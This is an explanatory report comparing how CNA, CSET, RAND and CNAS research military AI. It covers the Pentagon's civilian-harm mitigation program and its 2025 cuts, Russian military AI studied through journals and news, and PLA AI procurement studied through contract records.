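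CNAS and CSET have studied the danger to civilians mainly through research on autonomous weapons and AI failures. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), for example, Paul Scharre of CNAS warned that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets before anyone stopped it. Neither organization appears to have published a study of past casualties on the scale of CNA's. Such a study would be difficult without access to military records.

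### What became of the Pentagon's civilian protection program

In August 2022 the department adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. It opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence the next year. Michael McNerney, the lead author of RAND's review, became the center's head, as Perez (2023) reported in *Pentagon taps official to oversee civilian protection in war zones*. CNA also continued its research for the department. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) addresses how to protect civilians in a major war, a task for which the RAND team had found military commands unprepared.

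The program shrank quickly after Pete Hegseth became defense secretary in 2025. Turse (2026) obtained an unreleased report on the center for *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. The center had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year. It also scrapped a database of civilian harm records, although RAND had urged the department to store such data better.

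At the same time, the center developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Lewis and Ilachinski had instead proposed warning crews before they struck. A faster assessment still comes after the strike, and it may be of little use if commanders don't act on the center's work. Wes Bryant, the center's former chief of harm assessments, told Turse that most of that work was "being thrown into the wind."

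The DoD Inspector General (2026) evaluated the 2022 plan in May. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the evaluation said the department had made progress until 2025 but had since been shutting down parts of the program. Hegseth had not announced a formal decision. The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) added that the department hadn't fully implemented any of the required measures.

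Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior commanders had advised Hegseth to keep the Pentagon's civilian-protection program. Rose describes the poll of commanders in WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). The options included a 65 percent staff cut and a small central office, and the commanders objected unanimously.

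Civilian deaths have added to the pressure on the Pentagon. It acknowledged that US operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). In February 2026, a US strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Current and former officials said the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year (Allam, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, 2026). Their judgment is plausible given the results in Afghanistan, but nobody can calculate how many lives the program would have saved.

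By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration. But *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that the following month it sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian protection group the United States had helped found.

Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, researchers outside the department, argued in *From Promise to Peril* (2026) that the cuts had contributed to more civilian casualties and left victims without a way to seek amends. Lewis was still leading CNA's research on civilian harm in August 2024, but CNA's 2025 overview of its AI center lists David Broyles and Erin Mohres as the contacts. Lewis's current post is unclear.

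## What does each contribute on Chinese and Russian military AI?

CNA's analysts can watch American crews try out new software, but they cannot do the same on Chinese or Russian ships. In their published research on foreign militaries, all four organizations rely heavily on open sources, materials anyone can obtain, such as newspapers, military journals, laws and purchasing records. They differ mainly in which of these sources they read and whether they quantify what they find.

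### Russian laws, journals and news reports

CNA traces its work with Russian-language sources to studies of Soviet naval doctrine in the 1960s. Its broadest public study of Russian AI is *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021). The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Department of Defense's AI office, commissioned the yearlong project.

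The team read laws, official statements, manufacturers' product information, conference papers and professional military journals. It used mostly official documents for the chapter on government but relied more on Russian news reports for the military chapter. That makes the military chapter harder to trust, because a news report about a weapon may simply repeat its maker's claims. Many people who write about AI don't understand it well, so the team asked CNA's own AI center for help with the technology, but it didn't attempt a technical review.

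Edmonds and colleagues found that state-owned companies led Russian AI and that the federal government funded a large share of it. Some Russians worried that this discouraged risk-taking. Russia was also short of specialists, partly because many had left for better-paid jobs abroad.

The Russian armed forces mainly wanted AI to manage information for commanders and to give machines more autonomy. Many Russian experts thought a human operator should stay involved in decisions. Others expected fully autonomous weapons, partly because of what they believed the United States was planning.

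ASCF's *Algorithmic Warfare Russia Expanding Fleet of AI-Enabled Weapons*, a reposted press article about the CNA study, gives one example of Russian equipment, a command system "with AI elements" that received data on targets in real time. Commanders then chose how to attack each type of target. It is unclear from the phrase "AI elements" which part of the job the AI did.

Much of the groundwork for CNA's report came from a biweekly newsletter that its Russia team started in 2020. The fifth issue, *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), came out that July, and the team had produced more than twenty issues by the time it finished the report.

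CNA used a mix of sources. Its issue of July 18, 2022, for example, drew on the business newspaper *Kommersant*, Russian defense ministry footage of mine-clearing robots, and posts on the messaging service Telegram. In one post, the editor of a Russian defense magazine suggested giving every tank small, expendable drones that could look over the next hill. The post is useful evidence of what Russian experts were thinking about. The footage calls for more caution because the ministry chose what to show.

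### What the war in Ukraine has changed

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the first hard test of the CNA team's account. That September, the team revisited it in a short paper with the same main title, CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022). The analysts had found no evidence in open sources that Russian forces were using AI in Ukraine, but they added that AI is hard to spot because it usually has no visible signs. A video of a drone strike, for example, may not show whether a pilot or a program guided the drone.

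The analysts called the outlook for Russian AI "bleak". Sanctions had cut Russia off from chips and foreign partners, and specialists were leaving even faster than before. The state was tightening its hold on the field, consistent with the 2021 report. In August 2022 the defense ministry announced a new department for AI in weapons development.

The forecast now looks too pessimistic about drones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), described a gradual move toward machines that make their own decisions at the front. Bondar also concluded that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system, according to The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* (2026).

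The 2021 finding of a weak technological base has held up better. In 2025, T2COM, the US Army's training and modernization command, still judged that Russia's AI sector was lagging. A country with a lagging AI sector can still put useful software on drones, because this doesn't require building the world's best AI models.

The Russian state has also continued to direct AI development. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, AI and unmanned systems are priorities at every level of Russian policymaking, although official strategies usually present them as civilian or dual-use projects.

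Like the earlier CNA work, a CNAS commentary (2024) described Russia as seeing AI largely as an aid to data analysis and decision-making. It added that Russia was likely to use AI in commanding its nuclear forces.

CNA returned to the military journals in August 2025. Michael Petersen, Paul Schwartz and Gabriela Iveliz Rosa-Hernandez read *Voennaia Mysl'* (*Military Thought*) and similar publications to find out what Russia's military elite had learned from three years of war. They found that it had learned surprisingly little, and called its thinking a mixture of "confirmation bias and technological fetishism." Most writers in the journals thought their prewar ideas were correct and blamed the setbacks on poor planning and Western aid to Ukraine. They expected AI, newer uncrewed systems and better tactics to solve the problems.

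Journals are good evidence of how senior officers think but weaker evidence of what frontline units do. The CNA team noted that tactics had changed a great deal and strategic ideas very little.

CNA's Russia Studies Program was still active in December 2025, when CNA advertised the program's classified and unclassified studies, workshops and war games. Its AI newsletter appears to have stopped, though no announcement of its closure has been found. The latest issue that is easy to find is number 45, dated September 7, 2022.

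### CNA's reading of the Chinese press

CNA has a separate division for China and the Indo-Pacific. Its public work on Chinese military AI resembles the newsletter on Russia. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* is a biweekly digest of news and policy. A monthly companion, *PLA UPDATE*, covers the Chinese armed forces more generally and draws on Chinese media in Chinese and English, according to CNA's *Our Research*.

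The February 24, 2022 issue of CNA's digest summarized the role of AI in a national five-year plan and reported that the city of Jinan had announced more than 50 projects with an "intelligent" component. The June 16 issue focused on *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper. One article predicted that self-organizing systems of humans and machines would fight future wars, while another reported that Xi Jinping, China's leader, considered humans the decisive factor. By covering both articles, the digest helps readers notice such differences in emphasis.

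CNA's newsletters don't measure how much AI the PLA buys, and the issues that are easy to find date from 2022. CNA has published little on this subject compared with CSET, but it may have done work that isn't public. Its first AI center told US officials with the right credentials that they could ask for additional reports.

### Counting the PLA's contracts

CSET's best-known research on the PLA relies on purchasing records. Chinese military units publish many of their contracts online, partly to attract suppliers, and researchers can collect them in bulk.

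The approach goes back to *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), in which Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET examined more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 and found 343 equipment contracts related to AI. About 1.9 percent of the public contracts the PLA awarded from April to November concerned AI or autonomy. They estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military. In a companion study, CSET compared American and Chinese purchases from the same months in seven categories, including logistics, training and target recognition.

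McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, repeated the exercise with newer records and a language model. "Military-civil fusion" is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defense work. The team worked in five steps:

1. It collected notices of contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Each named the product and the winner, and about three quarters gave a price.
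2. It searched the notices for Chinese terms such as "neural network" and "swarm", then sorted the matches by the words in their titles. "Drone" counted as a sign of AI, for example, but "drone" together with "battery" counted against it.
3. Separately, it had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini judge whether each notice fitted CSET's definition of AI-related.
4. If the title words and the model agreed, the team accepted the result. If they disagreed, a person read the notice and decided.
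5. The model then extracted the prices, bidders and winners, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

This produced 2,857 AI-related notices. But CSET's definition is broad and includes anything that "may involve" AI, hardware that could run it, and the collection or labeling of data. Title words that counted toward AI included "server", "software" and "data". The model would have caught some ordinary computer purchases that the title search wrongly counted as AI, but if both made the same mistake, a person would have noticed only in a spot check.

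The 2,090 notices with prices add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That is around $268 million a year, or a sixth of CSET's estimate for 2020. The earlier figure was an estimate of all the PLA's AI spending, while the later one is a sum of published prices, so the difference doesn't mean that spending fell. Any total depends heavily on assumptions about contracts that outsiders can't see.

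Purchases seem to be growing. The team counted 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. (The report calls this a 16 percent increase, but its own counts give 20 percent.)

McFaul and colleagues then studied the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts, counting each subsidiary's contracts toward its parent where the link was public. Eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties, led by the electronics group CETC. But nearly three quarters of the 338 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

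The smaller companies that CSET treats as an emerging group were already prominent in 2020, when most of the AI equipment suppliers in *Harnessed Lightning* were private companies founded after 2010. The newer study is therefore stronger evidence that the group has lasted than that it is new. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that some of the companies may have undisclosed state ties.

Secret contracts are the largest gap in the data. The team wrote that its data "almost certainly underestimates" what the PLA buys and can't be treated as representative. The missing contracts probably differ systematically from the public ones. A company that does well in a public contract may later receive invitation-only work, so the public records may show the PLA's early experiments better than the systems it ends up using.

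### What the PLA is asking for

An award notice shows who won a contract but often includes little detail about the product. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) therefore uses requests for proposals, in which the PLA describes what it wants. The researchers used the same sorting method to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. A language model translated them, and the researchers read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

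The PLA wanted AI for nearly every kind of military information work. Many of its requests were for ways to find American ships and submarines or counter American satellites. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and others were for deepfakes and tools to recognize people by their gait. Many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver, and most budgets were small. Probasco and colleagues concluded that the PLA was trying out many ideas quickly. They found no requests for major weapons systems, which fits the view that the most important purchases happen elsewhere.

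The study by Probasco and colleagues is harder to check than its predecessor, *Harnessed Lightning*. CSET put the raw contract data for the earlier study online, but Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual requests because the documents are sensitive and no longer accessible. They invite readers to contact them about sources.

| CSET study | Records | AI-related records | What they show best |
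|---|---|---|---|
| *Harnessed Lightning* | Equipment contracts from 2020 | 343 | AI's share of public purchases |
| McFaul and colleagues | Award notices from 2023 and 2024 | 2,857 | Who supplies the PLA |
| Probasco and colleagues | Requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 | More than 9,000 | What the PLA wants |

The rising numbers don't measure the growth of Chinese military AI, because the studies count different kinds of documents.

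### Do writings or contracts reveal working systems?

RAND has looked more closely at how the PLA thinks about AI. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) studied its views on "intelligentization", the Chinese term for modernizing the armed forces with AI. They identified integrating AI into operations and strategy as the key to the PLA's goals, the most ambitious of which is to match or surpass the US military by mid-century.

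CNAS published Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), on the PLA's AI ambitions, when few American researchers were writing about them. Kania concluded that the United States had an early lead in the technologies of information-age warfare but that leadership in AI "could remain contested". This conclusion concerns the balance of power and only indirectly addresses whether AI could make a US-China crisis more dangerous. CNAS has since taken up that problem through unofficial talks with Chinese experts.

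CSET's 2026 study reports that the PLA has asked for systems that scan news and social media to predict political events. If Chinese leaders came to rely on these systems, one could misread an American signal during a crisis. Probasco and colleagues recommend talks with China about such tools. The requests show that China is interested in them, but not that its leaders trust them.

CSET therefore emphasizes purchases, while RAND emphasizes integration. In *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET argued that most research on military AI focused on what states hoped to do, and that contracts better showed what the PLA could already obtain. Unlike an officer's article praising AI, a purchase takes money and usually a description of the product. But it may still achieve little without the integration RAND emphasizes. For example, the PLA could buy excellent software for recognizing ships and fail to connect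 it to the crews who fire the missiles.

CSET also uses writings, which can reveal doubts that would never appear in a contract. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles to identify the technological obstacles that Chinese defense experts saw. In 2026, Probasco and colleagues conceded that their documents don't show whether any proposal led to a working system.

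Russia's experience supports this caution. CNA's 2021 report included a long appendix of Russian military systems related to AI and autonomy, yet the same program could find no AI in use during the first months of the war in Ukraine. The PLA hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so nobody has been able to compare its purchases with its performance in combat.

The comparison matters less for some policy decisions. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) uses the procurement records to argue for restrictions on American AI chips. The PLA's requests include chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, and Chinese models trained on American hardware. These requests are direct evidence that the PLA wants this technology, whether or not the resulting systems ever work.
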